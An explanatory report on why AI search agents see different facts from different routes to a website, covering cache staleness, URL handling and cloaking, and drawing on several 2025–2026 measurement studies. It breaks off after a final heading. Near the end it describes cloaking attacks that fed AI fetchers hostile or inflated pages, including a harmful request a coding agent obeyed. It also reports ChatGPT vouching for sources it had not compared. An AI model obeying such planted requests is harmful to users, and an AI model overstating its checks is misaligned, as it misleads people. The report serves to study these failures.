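# How language-model agents handle websites that give different facts by different routes

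## What does it mean for a web source to say different things by different routes?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a search, opening a page or clicking a button, reads the result, and then picks its next action. Many people now get facts from websites through agents and never open the pages themselves. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), a measurement study of commercial AI search, cites data from the network company Cloudflare showing that page requests stemming from questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold on its network during 2025.

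The text an agent receives can differ from the text a person would see. A website may serve different content for what looks like the same page, depending on the route: the address, the software requesting the page, the visitor's login and location, the time of the request, and whether the text comes from the site itself or from an earlier copy. We call each of these different contents a version.

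Suppose a search index lists a museum's closing time as 5 pm, but the museum's live page gives it as 6 pm. At 4:30 pm, a user asks an agent whether it is still worth setting out. A wrong answer would do little harm here, but the same kind of conflict could occur with a drug dose or a visa rule.

### How a page reaches the model

The loop usually starts with a search. The agent sends a query to a search tool, which consults a search index, a database of pages that a search engine's programs (crawlers) copied from the web beforehand. The tool returns a list of addresses, each with a title and a snippet, a line or two of text from the indexed copy. For the museum, the snippet gives 5 pm, and the agent could answer at this point.

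The model could also request the whole page. The fetcher, the program inside the AI service that requests web pages for the model, may then send a live request to the museum's server or reuse a stored copy (a cache) from an earlier question, possibly another user's. Unless the tool attaches a retrieval time, the model can't tell from the text which one it received.

Chen and colleagues split this work into fetching, reading and reusing, and compare each stage to an older kind of web software. When the service fetches a page, it resembles a browser, which requests pages for one user. When it reads the page, it resembles a transcoding proxy, which rewrites pages on their way to a device, because it reduces the page to a form the model can take in. When it answers later questions from the same copy, it resembles a shared cache. Publishers rely on customary rules for browsers, crawlers and caches,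 but an agent fits none of these roles completely, so the company behind the service chooses which rules to follow. The museum's webmaster can therefore correct the closing time on the site and still have no dependable way to correct the copies that AI services hold.

Retrieved evidence is any text that the search and fetch tools give the model. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without looking anything up. Some agents also keep a site memory, a lasting record of a website's pages, facts and procedures that the agent builds up over its visits. A note the agent made there in March can supply yet another closing time.

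### Where the versions come apart

Some differences begin at the site's own server. Others arise later, inside the search engine or the AI service, and the site owner may not be at fault. For example, a museum's site can give every visitor a closing time of 6 pm, and someone who asks an AI service can still be told 5 pm.

A server can choose its reply based on who seems to be asking. A browser or bot normally sends a short text identifying itself, called the user-agent string; OpenAI's fetcher, for example, sends the name ChatGPT-User. The server also sees the visitor's network address, which often shows whether the request comes from a home connection or a data centre. Site owners have ordinary reasons for using this information, such as working around bugs in an old browser. They can also use it to cloak, which means deliberately showing different content to different kinds of visitor.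 *A Whole New World* (2025), a paper on attacking web agents with cloaking, describes three techniques. The server can look for particular user-agent strings. It can compare the network address with a list of addresses belonging to security companies and data centres, and show those visitors a harmless page while people at home get the malicious one. It can also send a different version to crawlers that do not run JavaScript, the programs inside a page.

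The user-agent string is weak evidence of identity, since any program can send any name. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), which traced chatbots' sources by planting unique markers on websites, warns that faking makes controls based on user-agent strings even less reliable. HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, allows a server to assume that a program using another's name wants the replies meant for that other program. So a fetcher that presents itself as an ordinary Mac browser may well get the version of a page meant for browsers. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher presents itself this way.

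Small differences in an address can lead to different pages. The http and https forms of an address belong to separate namespaces, so a server can keep different pages under them. Adding text after a question mark also makes a different address. The services that Chen and colleagues tested treat addresses with different tags as different pages, so a link in the museum's newsletter with a tracking tag on the end can lead to a fresh copy of a page while the plain address still leads to an old one.

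The search index and the live page differ mostly in age. It is easy to overestimate how often agents reach the live page. Many of the chatbots in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* seem to take their content from search results without visiting the site directly. Even an agent that "opens" a page may not contact the site. Google's documentation, as Chen and colleagues report it, describes a fetch tool that reads a page from an index cache if the page is in the index, and contacts the site only otherwise.

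Scripts can also cause a site to give different facts by different routes. A server sends HTML, the source text of the page, and often JavaScript, which the visitor's browser runs to fill in the rest. If a script supplies the museum's hours, a person sees them, but a fetcher that does not run scripts gets a page with no hours or with a leftover default. Even an agent that uses a real browser may get different information depending on which view of the page it reads. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, note that the page's underlying structure exposes meanings that pixels can obscure, whereas screenshots keep visual relationships that a text rendering lacks. For example, a screenshot shows that "5 pm" is crossed out beside "6 pm", but extracted text may contain only the two times in a row.

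What a site shows can also depend on the information it has about the visitor. HTTP treats each request as independent, so sites use cookies and similar devices to link one visitor's requests into a session. Dong and colleagues observe that the same action on the web can have different consequences depending on login, session history, background updates and changes made by other services. Members of the museum might see a late opening that the public does not. A museum with several branches might show the one nearest to the visitor, but an agent's requests may come from a data centre in another country.

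Time cuts across all of these. Pages change, and a copy is only as current as the fetch that made it.

### One address, several representations

Very little of this breaks the web's rules. The 2004 recommendation on web architecture from W3C, a consortium that develops many of the web's standards, describes content negotiation, in which a server can deliver the same thing from a single address in several forms, called representations. For example, a browser set to Spanish can receive a Spanish page and a browser set to English an English one from the same address. HTTP lets the server choose based on preferences that the client states, and also on the network address or parts of the user-agent string. The server can add a Vary header that lists the parts of the request that influenced its choice, which in principle would alert a careful reader that other versions may exist. But nothing in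 HTTP checks the content of the pages, so the Spanish and English versions may give different closing times.

A web resource's owner is responsible for keeping its representations in agreement. W3C recommends that owners provide representations "consistently and predictably", and warns that improper content negotiation can produce inconsistent ones. It illustrates the broader problem of inconsistency with a story about a man called Dirk, who follows a friend's link to a weather page for Oaxaca. On the first day he gets an error, and on the second he gets news that is two weeks old. On the third the page shows a forecast of sunshine, but his friends in Oaxaca tell him by phone that it is raining. Dirk and the friend who sent the link conclude that the site's owners are unreliable. They could base that conclusion on three visits and a phone call, but an agent that fetches a page once has much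 less evidence.

Website owners may soon have more versions of their content to maintain. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites offer content optimised for agents alongside human-readable content while the web adapts to agents, and that agents declare in their requests who they are, whom they represent and what they intend. The proposal involves no deception, but when a fact changes, somebody would have to remember to update it in both versions.

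### Four explanations of a contradiction

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for cases where a model's sources of information disagree. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, text in the model's context contradicts its parametric knowledge. In an inter-context conflict, pieces of text in the context contradict one another. In an intra-memory conflict, the parametric knowledge is itself inconsistent, so the model answers differently when the same question is phrased differently. "Memory" here means parametric knowledge, not an agent's notes. The conflict between the museum's snippet and its live page is an inter-context conflict. A conflict between a live page and the agent's own site memory is also inter-context, at least when the agent loads its old note back as text, because the note is then another document in the context.

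This classification locates the disagreement but is silent on its cause, and the cause is what decides the right response. There are four candidates.

Two routes may give different facts because the fact has changed. For example, a museum may have extended its hours last week while the index still lists the old ones. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, names updated information as a prevalent cause of conflicts between what a model learned and what it reads. A sensible reader checks which text is newer and uses that one. The fetch date is a poor guide to a text's age, since a page fetched this minute may not have been updated for years.

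A page may be tailored to its audience. For example, a museum might close at 5 pm for the public and 6 pm for members, and its page might show each group only its own closing time. Both times are correct, so an agent would be wrong to reject either as false. A sensible agent finds out which group the user belongs to, or gives both times and says who each applies to.

A member of staff may have made an error, such as typing a 6 for a 5 or updating one page and forgetting the other. Choosing the newest text doesn't help much, because the typo may well be there. It helps to check a source that isn't affected by the same mistake, such as the booking system or the front desk by phone.

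The difference may also be deliberate deception. Museums have little motive for this, but a ticket seller running the page might show agents a later closing time to sell late-afternoon tickets. A sensible reader would then stop counting that seller's pages as evidence of the closing time, however many there were. The reader would look for a source with no stake in the sale and tell the user about the discrepancy.

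Published taxonomies divide conflicts differently. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), which presents a dataset of 5,781 conflicts within supplied texts, has six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Temporal conflicts correspond roughly to a changed fact. Misinformation seems to cover both honest mistakes and lies, which is reasonable if the only aim is to discard the false claim, but less so if the reader has to decide whether to trust the site again. Tailoring by route doesn't clearly fit any of the six, probably because nobody can detect it from the texts alone. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) is closer to the four explanations because it pairs each category of conflict among search results with an expected response, modelled on how a person would typically handle it.

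To tell the explanations apart, a reader needs provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from, when, and by what route. If two programs with different user-agent strings contact the museum's server in the same minute and receive different times, a change of hours is unlikely, but tailoring and deception are both still possible. If one program receives 5 pm on Monday and 6 pm on Tuesday by an otherwise identical route, a change or a correction is much more likely. Often the record is too incomplete to support either inference. The honest response is then to abstain, which means saying that the evidence does not settle the question. The user can still make a plan, because a visitor who plans around 5 pm will find the museum open under any of these explanations.

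### Receiving, noticing and resolving

Suppose the agent replies only "6 pm". It could have reached that answer in three ways. It may have opened the live page directly and never seen the 5 pm figure. It may have had both the snippet and the page in its context and missed the difference. Or it may have noticed the conflict, judged the live page to be newer, and left that reasoning out of its answer.

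There are three questions to ask about any agent in this position. The first is whether it receives both versions. This depends largely on the search engine, the fetcher and the stored copies, and on whether the agent checks more than once. A model can't reconcile two versions if it receives only one, however good its judgement. The second question is whether an agent that receives both versions notices that they conflict. The final answer isn't enough to test this. The agent has to mention the conflict, or do something that only makes sense if it noticed one, such as fetching the page again. The third question is whether an agent that notices the conflict resolves it well.

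A correct answer is not quite enough for the third question. An agent that always believes the live page gives the right museum hours when the hours have changed, but the wrong ones when the live page has the typo. In the members' case, it gives everyone only half the answer.

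## Which copy of a page does an AI service read?

The service around a model determines what its fetcher requests, how much of the reply reaches the model, and how long it uses a stored copy instead of the live page. In autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues measured these steps for several commercial services and found that agents often read a version of a page that differs from the one currently on the site.

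### How to tell a fresh page from a stored copy

Vendors reveal little about their fetchers, so Chen and colleagues ran two websites of their own and logged every request. One was behind Cloudflare and the other answered visitors directly, and almost all the findings from the two agreed. Every test page contained unguessable codes. Each question gave a service the address of a page and asked it to quote one of the codes exactly. A correct code meant the model had received the page's text, and the server log showed whether the service had contacted the site to get it.

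To detect reuse, the researchers asked a service about the same page twice, asking for a different code the second time. If the second answer was correct and the log contained no new request for the page, the service had kept the page itself and was not repeating its first answer. In other tests, they changed the page between the two questions, so the code in the answer showed which version the model had read.

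The tests ran from 15 September to 10 November 2026, usually with at least three runs per condition. They covered ten consumer apps, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the APIs (the interfaces that developers' programs use) of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. Google's page-reading tool behaved so erratically on the test sites that the researchers left it out of most controlled experiments and tested it on public pages instead.

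The models tested were not the vendors' best; OpenAI's, for example, was gpt-5-mini. This probably matters little for the findings about storage, since different models from the same vendor used the same stored copies. It could matter more where the model itself chooses whether to look at a page again.

### What gets lost between the server and the model

OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers normally send one request per question. xAI's sends a median of six in parallel, and in the study 8,286 of its requests came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks. Of 100 requests checked by hand, 62 came from internet or phone companies and 38 from hosting providers. A site that tailors its pages by region might therefore send xAI several versions of a page for a single question. The test pages were the same for every region, so the study couldn't show whether this happens.

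Sometimes the model gets no page. Anthropic's fetcher nearly always stopped after one error, while OpenAI's retried after server errors. Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt, the file in which a site lists what automated visitors may read. Blocking a page in that file should therefore keep Claude from reading the live version, but not OpenAI's and xAI's services.

A successful fetch can still lose part of the page. The researchers built pages with one code in ordinary text and four more that depended on scripts in various ways. No service returned any of the script-dependent codes. On two versions of the page, those codes were readable text in the HTML but were inside script tags, so the fetchers probably remove the contents of those tags before the model sees the page. One of these versions used JSON-LD, a block of structured data where a site can give search engines information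 about itself, such as opening hours. About 40% of the popular homepages that Chen and colleagues checked have a JSON-LD block.

RESONEO, a search-marketing consultancy, also planted tagged pages and read its own server logs. Its study *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) found that ChatGPT's page reader drops JSON-LD too. It also found that the page reader passes on text that a page's style rules hide from human visitors. If the museum's webmaster hides an old closing time instead of deleting it, people will see only the new one, but the model will get both.

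OpenAI's fetcher downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files, but the service then reported that it couldn't use them. Chen and colleagues traced this to the Content-Type header, where a server declares a file's format. When they served byte-identical text under five Content-Type labels, OpenAI's service read it as HTML or plain text but refused it as Markdown, XML or CSV. Anthropic's and xAI's services read it under all five. On public sites, OpenAI's service refused 98% of XML files. So if a museum corrects its hours in an XML feed but not on its web page, an agent using OpenAI's service will probably miss the correction.

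Only xAI's service had trouble with long pages. It downloaded pages of 1 and 2 MB in full but returned codes only from the first half megabyte, with no notice to the user that it had stopped there. OpenAI's and Anthropic's services returned every code up to 2 MB. The median homepage in the study was 158 KB, so most would fit within xAI's limit, but the service might miss a correction at the end of a very long document.

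### One customer's copy answers another's question

In every completed API trial, when OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI fetched a page for one customer, the next customer to ask about that page got the stored copy. This held even when the second request used a different model or came from another country. The version the server first gave the fetcher can therefore reach everyone who asks about the page while that copy is stored.

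The consumer apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat reused fetched pages across separate logins in every run, and Grok did so in two runs out of three. Gemini reused a page only for the same login, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for every question. Two people who ask different apps about the same page at the same time can easily get different versions of it.

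Site owners can use a standard header, Cache-Control, to state how long a copy of a page remains usable or to forbid storing it. Chen and colleagues served pages under 19 header settings and asked about each page again at intervals of up to 80 minutes. OpenAI's service reused every page for about half an hour, whatever the header. xAI's service never fetched a page again during the test. Anthropic's service also ignored the header at first, but from 17 October it fetched pages marked "no-store" again for each question. It still reused pages marked "private", which a cache shared between users should not store. None of the three API fetchers ever used HTTP's lightweight check for whether a page has changed since the last copy.

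### How old the copies are

OpenAI's service began to give updated answers about 30 minutes after the researchers edited a page. Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. In a longer test, xAI's service had downloaded its pages again by the check at 32 to 33 hours, while Anthropic's kept every HTML copy for over three days. Asking about a page repeatedly did not make OpenAI's or xAI's service keep its copy longer. The researchers didn't test this on Anthropic's service because its copies lasted too long.

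These were new pages on obscure domains, which services might treat differently from established sites, so Chen and colleagues also used eight public counters. These are web addresses that return a number that only rises, such as the height of the Ethereum blockchain. They asked each service for the current values every 45 minutes for about three days and compared the answers with their own record. On most counters, Google's median answer was almost current, while OpenAI's was about one hour behind, xAI's about eight and Anthropic's about eleven. Answers were no fresher for counters whose headers restricted storage. The worst case was a public random-number service run by NIST, the US standards institute, which publishes a new value every minute and forbids storage. In most rounds, Anthropic's service answered from a copy more than ten days old.

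Google's result may make its service look better than it is. Its tool uses an indexed copy where it has one, and Google Cloud's *URL context* warns developers that the index may be out of date. A search index seems unlikely to include a bare number that changes every few seconds, so the counters may mostly have tested Google's live route. When its fetch failed, Google's service sometimes gave an old value anyway, and its median answer in those rounds was more than a day behind.

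Ordinary pages are harder to judge, because a model may paraphrase or quote the wrong line. The researchers asked about 90 frequently changing homepages, each time 20 minutes after a warm-up question about the same page. Anthropic's API reports when it fetched a page, so the researchers could date its copies directly. Of its answers, 65% used a copy more than an hour old, and 7% used one more than a week old. The warm-up question must often have received an old copy too, perhaps one fetched for another customer. Copies less than an hour old shared about two thirds of their text with the live page, and copies between an hour and a week old shared less than half.

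The test was inconclusive for the other three services. Without a retrieval time, an outsider can't reliably tell a stale answer from a wrong one. With OpenAI, the researchers counted 10 answers that looked stale, but in 9 other cases the deliberately fresh comparison answer didn't match the page.

An eleven-hour lag will seldom matter for a museum that changes its hours twice a year, except on the day of a change, such as when a burst pipe closes the building at noon and the website announces it at once. Errors can also persist after a page is repaired. After a single error, Anthropic's service kept reporting the page as broken for as long as the researchers checked, up to about 11 hours after the repair. xAI's service did the same for "not found" errors but picked up repairs of other errors promptly.

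### When two addresses count as one page

A service that stores pages also needs a rule for deciding when two addresses lead to the same page. Chen and colleagues asked about one address, asked about an edited version of it 90 seconds later, and checked the log for a new request. In this table, "query" means the part of an address after the question mark.

| Edit to the address | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
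|---|---|---|---|
| Add a section marker (#entries) | Same page | Same page | Same page |
| Reorder the query items | Same page | Same page | Same page |
| Add a tracking item (utm_source=email) | New page | Same page | New page |
| Add an ordinary query item (x=1) | New page | New page | New page |
| Remove the whole query | New page | New page | New page |
| Add a trailing slash | New page | New page | Same page |
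| Capitalise the path | New page | New page | New page |
| Capitalise the hostname | Failed | Same page | Same page |
| Write out the default port (:443) | Same page | Failed | Same page |

The researchers found no common rule behind the differences. Internet standards leave some of these decisions to the software, including whether to use the same copy for addresses that differ only by a tracking item or a trailing slash, so the services break no rule by making different choices there. But either choice can mislead an agent. If an agent on xAI's service opens both the museum's tagged newsletter link and the plain address, it may get copies of different ages, which would make the site seem to contradict itself. Anthropic's service would avoid this by using one copy for both links.

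Merging addresses carries the opposite risk, that an agent may miss a real difference between pages. If a site has different pages at an address with and without a trailing slash, an agent on xAI's service that requests both before the stored copy expires can get the first page twice.

Shared copies could also expose one user's personal content to another, because many newsletters put a personal identifier in their links. Chen and colleagues tested this with a page whose content depended on such an identifier. One account asked about the page through its own link. Five minutes later, a second account asked through a link with a different identifier, and then through one with none. The second account never received the first one's content. OpenAI's and xAI's services kept the identifiers and fetched each address separately. Before downloading the page, Anthropic's service removed three of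 the five kinds of identifier that the researchers tried, and for those three everyone got the same generic copy. It treated addresses with the other two kinds as separate pages. The test covered only identifiers in links, through the APIs, and not pages that a site personalises with cookies or other headers.

### A new fetch and an old answer

An AI service can download the current version of a page and still answer from an older copy. Chen and colleagues changed a page, waited, and then asked a follow-up question. In about 60% of the follow-ups during which their log recorded OpenAI's fetcher downloading the new version, the answer still gave the old one. Anthropic's service never did this, and xAI's did it only in the tests with repaired error pages, in 2% of follow-ups.

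The evidence suggests that the model never received the new text, rather than receiving it and overlooking it. Outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens (the units of text a model reads) than updated ones, involved fewer search calls and took less time. The site received exactly one fetch per question, about three seconds in, whether the answer was old or new. One outdated answer leaked the tool's internal label for the page it had opened, and it quoted the old code.

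Chen and colleagues guess that the tool gives the model its stored copy of the page, and that the fetch only updates this copy for next time. Ordinary web caches can do the same to spare visitors a wait. If so, an updated answer would come from a second look at the page during the same question, after the update, which would also explain why updated answers cost more. OpenAI hides its tool's browsing steps and encrypts the model's reasoning, so outsiders can see only the request that reaches the site and the answer.

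RESONEO's own tests had led it to much the same explanation in July. Its server wrote a random fingerprint into each page it served, so a fingerprint repeated in an answer showed which visit had produced the copy. One ChatGPT account asked for a new page. Twenty-two minutes later, an unconnected account in another country asked for the same page and received the first account's fingerprint, and the server recorded no second visit. Repeated trials showed that ChatGPT stops reusing a copy without a new visit after somewhere between 25 and 31 minutes. After that, according to RESONEO, it still shows the old copy but fetches a new one in the background for whoever asks next. The lag on the public counters is also consistent with this explanation. Chen and colleagues asked for those values every 45 minutes, so a service that always answered from the copy fetched for the previous question would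 be at least 45 minutes behind.

The explanation is fairly convincing because two independent groups support it with different methods, though neither could see inside the tool. If it is right, people asking about the same rarely requested page could get different facts. RESONEO saw ChatGPT use a copy twelve days after making it, and Jérôme Salomon, a specialist at the software company Oncrawl who worked with RESONEO, found pages still in use 91 days after the last logged visit by an OpenAI robot. If nobody has asked about a small museum since September, the first person to ask in December could get September's hours and the second person the current ones. An agent that looks twice while answering one question might receive both versions from the same address, a few seconds apart. Neither study reports what a model does when this happens.

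### Contradictions that begin inside the service

In cases like these, the contradiction arises in the service's own storage, before the model reads anything. ChatGPT seems especially prone to this because it keeps at least two separately updated records of a page. According to RESONEO, a search crawler called OAI-SearchBot writes the snippets in the search index, while whole-page copies come mainly from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages in response to users' questions. A visit by ChatGPT-User refreshes the whole-page copy but not the snippet. In RESONEO's data, 13% of snippets were more than a month behind the crawler's visits. A snippet with 5 pm and a page copy with 6 pm can therefore both come from OpenAI's storage, long after the museum has updated its site.

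Most ChatGPT users would never encounter that conflict, because the model seldom opens pages. Across 1,249 answers that RESONEO captured in July 2026, ChatGPT opened about one in every 80 pages that its searches returned, nearly always in the slower reasoning mode on paid accounts. On free accounts, the model typically worked from titles and snippets of about 200 characters. These snippets can be old even for prominent sites. Of 308 Wikipedia results that carried a crawl date, 209 were between 8 and 90 days old.

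Stored copies can also hide a contradiction. An agent that reopens a page to check it will often read the same copy twice, in which case the match is not evidence about the live site. Asking another model from the same vendor may not help either, since the vendor's models share copies.

Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return* (2026), a blog post from a Japanese company that resells Anthropic's products, describes what looks like a real case. The author asked Claude about the size limits for tables in messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Claude answered 101 rows and 10,000 characters, and linked to the correct page of Slack's documentation. Claude repeated these limits each time the author switched models and asked again. The contradiction came to light only when ChatGPT, which uses separate storage, gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters,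 which the author confirmed on the live page. The author blames a stored copy, which would explain Claude's repeated answer, although nobody checked when the page had been retrieved.

### What the vendors document and what they have changed

Vendors disclose some of this to developers. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* says that the tool stores results, that these may not match the latest version of a page, and that each result includes its retrieval time. Versions from March 2026 onwards let developers turn off the use of stored copies, which is on by default. Classmethod found no such setting in the Claude chat app.

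OpenAI's *Web search* says the tool has live internet access by default and describes a setting that restricts it to stored content. "Live" evidently means that the tool can contact a site but doesn't always, since ChatGPT and OpenAI's API both answered from stored copies in the tests. Some business and government customers get no live access. For them, OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that results may be older than the live page and may not show when the page was stored. It also says that OpenAI promises no refresh schedule for any particular address. Chen and colleagues found no way to request a fresh copy from OpenAI or xAI, and none of the services they tested shows end users how old a copy is.

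No vendor appears to have replied publicly to the study by early December 2026. Anthropic changed how it treats "no-store" pages in October, before the study came out, so the change was probably not a response. It was also incomplete. The change held in every later run on the test sites, but the ten-day-old copies of the NIST page, which is also marked "no-store", turned up after it had taken effect.

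## Can an agent tell that other visitors are shown different facts?

A stored copy eventually expires, so an agent that checks again later will probably get the new version. A difference is harder to find when it depends on who requests the page. If a museum's server sends browsers a page with 6 pm and AI fetchers a page with 5 pm, an agent can open the page every day for a year and read 5 pm each time.

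The most useful evidence comes from *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, by Steven Seiden and colleagues. They built 20 websites that gave every visitor a different set of facts, then asked chatbots about the sites.

### Twenty websites with different facts for every visitor

The sites described invented people and companies, such as a surrealist painter. Each site's text was fixed except for ten details, such as a home town or an employer. When a new visitor arrived, the server picked random values for these details and saved them. That visitor saw the same page on every later visit, while other visitors saw different values. The researchers counted requests with the same user-agent string and network as one visitor. By that count, the average site had 592 visitors.

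The researchers call the planted values canary tokens. If a chatbot says that the painter grew up in a town that appeared only on the page sent to Google's crawler, it very probably got the page's text through Google.

The sites had been online for two months when the researchers questioned 22 chatbots in March and April 2026. In each session, they first asked for the facts. Their second question was whether the chatbot had found any variant websites, whether there were discrepancies, and whether the information was up to date.

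A chatbot might produce a planted value by luck, so the researchers linked a chatbot to a visitor only if its answers contained at least two of that visitor's values. They put the chance of one accidental match at about one in a thousand, and of two at about one in a million. They also discarded all numbers, values contained in longer ones, and values that the server had accidentally given out twice. This removed over 900 of the 2,325 matches in the first round, so the study is more likely to have missed a real link than to have reported a false one.

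The researchers traced answers from 18 of the 22 chatbots to the crawlers that had supplied the information. The other four returned nothing about the sites. Ten of the 18 repeated facts that the sites had served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. That is unsurprising for Google's Gemini and for Copilot, whose owner, Microsoft, runs Bing. The other eight of the ten, including Claude, Grok and Perplexity, repeated facts from another company's search engine. A site owner who wants to know what Claude tells people about the site may therefore have to check what the site sends to Brave's crawler.

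Even the crawler's name doesn't always identify which facts it was shown. Google's crawler visited under two user-agent strings that differed only in the browser's version number. The sites treated these as two visitors and gave each a different set of facts, and Gemini repeated facts from both sets.

The researchers then took ten sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that disallowed all bots. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still repeated facts from the sites in both conditions, presumably from search indexes and stored copies. Duck.ai stopped in both conditions and resumed when the sites came back online.

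ERNIE, Baidu's chatbot, seems to have switched versions when the sites went down. Until then, all its traceable facts had been served to what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser. Afterwards, it also gave facts that had been served to Baidu's search crawler. The researchers suggest that ERNIE may fall back on the crawler's copy when a live fetch fails, although they may have missed those facts in the first round. If ERNIE does fall back, a user who asks the same question before and during an outage could get two different home towns for the painter.

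Over the whole study, eight chatbots repeated facts served to more than one crawler: ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Llama, Perplexity, Qwen, Reka and Solar. Some of them must have mixed versions within a single session. In the first round, each chatbot had one session per site. Grok repeated facts served to a Chrome-like visitor in 19 of its 20 sessions and facts served to Googlebot in at least 12, so at least 11 sessions contained both. By the same calculation, at least four of Perplexity's sessions did too. The two versions may have supplied different details, such as the home town from one and the employer from the other, which would give the user a coherent biography that matches no version of the site.

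### One conversation with ChatGPT

The paper prints one full session, in which the researchers asked ChatGPT about the painter. ChatGPT answered that she grew up in Larrymouth, moved to Karenmouth after high school and now lives in South Daisy. Every citation led to her own website. When the researchers then asked about variant websites and discrepancies, ChatGPT replied that it had found none, that no other source gave conflicting information, and that its earlier answer was the most up-to-date and accurate available.

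ChatGPT may have been right about the text it had read, but the same address had given other visitors many different versions of her life. In the first round, all the facts in its answers that could be traced had been served to one crawler, OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, so it had probably seen only one version. It was wrong to vouch for text it hadn't read. It could have said that it had found a single source and had nothing to compare it with.

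One discrepancy was visible to ChatGPT. In the researchers' question, the painter founded an "Artists' Community of surrealism", but ChatGPT calls it a "Guild" in its answer and doesn't mention the change. Little can be concluded from this, because the researchers disguised the painter's name and web address for publication and may have changed the group's name too.

This one example can't show how often chatbots notice such differences. The paper gives no rate of noticed discrepancies for ChatGPT or any other chatbot, because the second question was meant to elicit facts from further crawlers. A direct question about discrepancies could have produced up to 360 answers in the first round alone, which covered 18 chatbots and 20 sites. Grok's answers would be the most interesting, since it demonstrably had facts from two versions.

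### What a single vantage point can reveal

A vantage point is the combination of client identity, network and address from which someone sees a site. From a single vantage point, an agent can receive the same text from a museum site that tells everyone it closes at 5 pm and from one that tells AI fetchers 5 pm but people 6 pm. To tell the two sites apart, the agent would need something from outside the page, such as a second route, a report on another site, or a user who can read out the closing time from their own screen.

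A little probability shows how much extra routes help. Suppose a site has two versions, and an agent checks it by n independent routes, each of which gets the second version with probability q. The agent misses the difference if all its routes get the second version, which has probability qⁿ, or if they all get the first, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing both versions is therefore

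1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the site splits its visitors evenly (q = 0.5), an agent that tries three routes has a 1 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.75 chance of seeing both versions. If only one visitor in ten gets the second version (q = 0.1), the chance falls to 1 − 0.001 − 0.729 = 0.27, so the agent will usually miss the second version. For a 95% chance of seeing both, the agent needs six routes when q = 0.5 and 29 when q = 0.1.

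If a site always gives the same visitor the same version, as the canary sites did, repeat visits don't count as extra routes. A thousand visits by one route count as a single draw, so n = 1 and the formula gives 1 − q − (1 − q) = 0 for any q.

In practice, an agent's routes to a website are rarely independent. If a server sorts visitors by whether they declare themselves to be AI, ten declared fetchers will all get the same version, while one ordinary browser would get the other. Which routes the agent picks can therefore matter more than how many it uses. On the canary sites, two visitors with different identities would have been enough to reveal the difference, so fetching from several vantage points is an obvious remedy.

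### How easily a site can recognise an agent

Many AI fetchers identify themselves, so a site can easily single them out. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) left general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini out of their experiments because their simple page requests made them trivial to detect. The researchers instead studied six web agents that operate a real browser, a harder case for detection.

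They used fingerprinting, which identifies a visitor from many small technical details of its software and connection. They sent the agents, some older automation tools and human visitors to their own test sites, and trained a classifier on nearly 1,400 of these visits. Using all the details, it identified the type of visitor correctly 99.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 93.1% with browser details alone, and 80.6% with only the network address and the opening of the encrypted connection. A site's server has the address and connection details before it sends anything, so it can use them to choose which version to send, whereas scripts collect most of the browser details after the page has loaded.

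Some of the agents had stealth modes, which often made them easier to detect because the disguised settings were inconsistent. For example, one agent's stealth mode reported a permission setting that doesn't exist in standard browsers.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) distinguished six agents from one another, from people and from traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy. Their classifier used both technical details and behaviour such as mouse movements, and behaviour takes time to observe. After three requests, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was only a little over 60%.

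These numbers would probably be lower on the open web. In the study by Fayolle and colleagues, all the human visits came from two Linux computers, whereas a real site gets visits from many kinds of phones and browsers. Agents that ran on the user's own machine were also harder to identify by their connection, because they shared the user's network and often the user's browser. Even so, an agent has little reason to assume that a site will classify it as human.

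### Demonstrations with deceptive pages

*OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), a report by SPLX, which sells AI security, describes two tests of cloaking. In the first, people who opened an invented designer's website saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI visitors saw a page calling her a "Notorious Product Saboteur". OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the hostile version. SPLX complains that neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged the inconsistency.

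This complaint is a bit unfair, since a tool that receives only the hostile page has no inconsistency to report. It could still have flagged that it is odd for a designer to publish an attack on herself on her own website.

The second test offered no such clue. SPLX invented five job candidates and gave AI visitors a more impressive version of one candidate's résumé. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. When the same model read the résumés that people see, it scored her 26 and ranked her last. The other four candidates got identical scores both times, so random variation probably doesn't explain the difference. But SPLX reports only one ranking for each condition, and the second ranking used downloaded files instead of live pages.

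*A Whole New World* reports a test of one coding agent with three models from 2025, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The agent-only page contained a harmful request that the human version lacked, and the agent complied whichever model it ran. The paper doesn't give the number of trials. The test also measured only whether the agent would obey the request. The agent could not have known that people got a different page, but it could have refused the request because it was harmful.

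### Pages and advertisements made for agents

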